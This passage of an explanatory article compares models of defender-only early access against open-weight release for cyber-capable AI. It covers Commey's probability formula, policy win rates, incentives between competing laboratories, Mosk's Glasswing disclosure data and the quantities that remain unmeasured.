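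The model also assumes that the attacker has no substitute during the 168 days, such as a stolen account or an equally good open-weight model. But Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within that time, and some attackers may have had other substitutes earlier.

### Adding substitutes

In Commey's model, attackers can obtain a substitute at any time, and do so at a rate of λ per year. A defender with early access takes a random time to put protection in place, averaging 1/μ years (a rate of μ per year). The laboratory releases the AI model publicly after τ years.

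The chance that the defender finishes in a very short interval dt, at time t, is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Assuming that the two are independent, the chance of both is μe^(−(μ+λ)t)dt. Adding up these chances from the start of the period to its end gives the probability that the defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before public release:

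P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the period never ended. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before public release.

Suppose the period lasts three months and attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, so τ is 0.25 and λ is 2. If the defender takes 63 days on average, μ is about 5.8 and P is about 0.64. If the defender takes a year on average, μ is 1 and P is only about 0.18. The table shows what happens when the laboratory extends the period:

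| Defender's average time | Three months | Six months | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Six months | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

For the slowest defender, cutting the average time from a year to six months raises P from 0.18 to 0.32, while doubling the length of the period raises it only to 0.26. Even if the laboratory never released the model, this defender would lose to the attackers two times out of three. In a harsher example from Commey, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year period succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

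These inputs are illustrative. Six months is close to the measured open-weight lag, but that lag is the time between two releases. An attacker might gain access sooner by stealing a login on the first day, or might need months after an open-weight release to obtain hardware and learn to use the model. The 63-day average also leaves out the time needed to find the flaws.

The formula also assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute in any week. But an open-weight release gives the model to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day. If attackers could not get a substitute until exactly six months had passed, a three-month period would give the 63-day defender a success rate of 0.77 instead of 0.64. The rate for a defender who needs a year would rise only from 0.18 to 0.22.

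### When each policy wins

A high P doesn't settle whether early access is the best policy, because release also affects ordinary users, casual criminals and defenders who were not chosen. Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access** keeps the model on the provider's computers.
- **A defender-only period** gives chosen defenders the model first and ends with safeguarded open weights.
- **Safeguarded open weights** are available to everyone immediately, with safeguards that skilled users can remove.
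- **Minimally restricted open weights** have few safeguards to begin with.

GLM-5.3 is the 2026 release closest to Commey's defender-only period, because Z.ai gave partners access for two weeks and then published the weights. Anthropic ended its general restriction by releasing a hosted model with safeguards, which does not exactly match any of the four policies.

With Commey's starting values, a defender-only period of 1.72 years did slightly better than immediate safeguarded release. The period is so long partly because he assumes that attackers need more than a year on average to find a substitute. Besides giving defenders a head start, the period postpones losses that nobody can reverse once the weights are public. The program could not choose a period of more than two years, and Commey warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

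He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how common casual misuse is and how much wider access benefits everyone else. He repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for each input. The table shows how often each policy won:

| Policy | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-only period | 31.3% | 23.7% |
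| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access won only 7.7% of the time with the narrow ranges, so its success depends heavily on which values Commey considered plausible. The percentages are shares of the combinations he tried and don't measure how likely a policy is to be best in the real world. Many of the defender-only period's wins were also close. In the main set, 118 of its 642 wins were by less than 0.01, when the typical margin was 0.227.

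The results are more useful for showing which conditions favour each policy. Controlled access ranked first 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was lowest and 38.2% when it was highest. It did worse when attackers found substitutes quickly or when wider access had large benefits. Safeguarded open weights did much better when many independent defenders could improve one another's security.

Restriction can leave attackers better equipped than defenders, a problem similar to the "offensive overhang" that IAPS warned about. Under Commey's starting values, attackers find a substitute in about 13 months on average, while defenders without early access take about 17. A defender-only period still produces a better result under these values because the chosen defenders act much sooner, in about five months.

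### How the assumptions differ

| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access during the period | Previous model only | Any substitute the attacker finds |
| Defender's work | Separate steps to find, patch, test and ship, then nine weeks of installation | One average time from access to working protection |
| Patch diffing | Included | Left out |
| Defenders without early access | Not represented separately | Have to find a substitute or wait for release |
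| Source of the numbers | Language models, industry repair times and assumed costs | Illustrative assumptions |

Landolt and colleagues therefore better explain why patches arrive late, while Commey better explains why a restriction may fail. Neither model includes a realistic backlog. Landolt and colleagues consider at most three vulnerabilities at once, while Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 by November. If a maintainer can patch 20 flaws during the period and receives 100, no more than 20% will have a patch in time, whatever value the formula gives for P.

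*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations that have limited capacity for repairs and get worse at sorting reports when overloaded. Its results suggest that finding flaws faster is not enough on its own. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow while it remains unpatched, so a long queue of flaws does more harm than its length would suggest.

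Another assumption of both release models is that the restriction does not affect when a rival's model arrives. Ding (2026) questions this in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A laboratory that publicly warns about a dangerous ability also reveals that it has probably made progress, and a competitor may speed up its own research in response. If announcing a defender-only period shortened attackers' average wait for a substitute from six months to four, P in the three-month example would fall from 0.64 to 0.59 for the defender who takes 63 days. Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

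### What is best for the laboratory and for everyone else

Landolt and colleagues' game assumes an unusually public-spirited laboratory that counts everything defenders gain from a delay. In their main result, the 24-week period was worth 3.48 units to defenders and cost the laboratory 1.2 units. A laboratory that counted only a quarter of the defenders' gain would value the period at 0.87 units, less than its cost, and would prefer immediate release to a 24-week delay. It might still prefer a shorter delay to immediate release.

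Competition adds to this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that keep the profits from moving fast but share the risk of a catastrophe. In that model, one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race, because its rivals still gain as much from hurrying. A common rule for all laboratories works much better. Gan models catastrophe in general, but a company deciding how long to delay a cyber model faces a similar problem.

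Commey points out that companies can also restrict a model for too long. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and usage data, and makes customers dependent on the provider, whether or not it gives defenders a head start. Other companies may publish weights too early, to establish a technical standard or weaken a competitor's product, while someone else is harmed by misuse. Whether a company restricts a model for too long or releases it too early therefore depends on how it makes money.

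Ding finds a related problem with rewards for warning the public. If a laboratory's only benefit from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm itself, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even though they sometimes spur a rival. That reduction is no longer guaranteed when the laboratory gets some other reward. Ding discusses subsidies, but publicity could have the same effect. This is a more precise version of the complaint that Anthropic was marketing through fear.

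### A first test against real data

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares public vulnerability records for 13 large American members of Project Glasswing, which had early access, with those for Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not use Anthropic's models. The members more than doubled their disclosures relative to the companies without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Large companies therefore seem to have avoided the backlog that many volunteer maintainers faced.

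The share of members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4% before the launch, but the number exploited did not change. If, hypothetically, attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws in one period and 14 of 2,500 in the next, the share would fall by 60% even though the number exploited stayed the same. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence for the prediction of Landolt and colleagues' model that early access reduces attacks.

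Mosk also found an effect that neither release model includes. Independent researchers who had worked only on the members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some companies without access may therefore have benefited from Glasswing indirectly.

The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic did not choose the members at random, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also could not see when users installed the patches, which is one of the most important quantities in both models.

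### What needs measuring

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that his model needs. The table combines most of them with the weekly probabilities from Landolt and colleagues' model:

| Quantity | Best evidence so far | What would be better |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' time to get a usable substitute | Open-weight lag | Dates of thefts, resales and weight releases, plus the time needed for hardware and setup |
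| Chosen defenders' time from access to installed protection | Industry repair times | Dates for every stage of each repair, including installation |
| Other defenders' time to get a substitute | Almost none | Surveys of hospitals, small vendors and maintainers |
| Weekly chance of success at each step | A panel of language models | Timed trials on unfamiliar software |
| Misuse by people who could not attack before release | Almost none | Investigations that record which model an attacker used and what else was available |
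| Legitimate defensive work that safeguards block | Individual cases such as Hugging Face | Refusal rates and the time needed to get an exemption |

The first two rows matter most for deciding whether a head start can work. Attackers have good reason to hide when they get a substitute, so estimates of that time will probably remain rough. Defenders' times are much easier to collect. As a condition of early access, a laboratory could require members to report when they find each flaw, patch it and install the fix. It could then publish the combined figures once the flaws are no longer secret.
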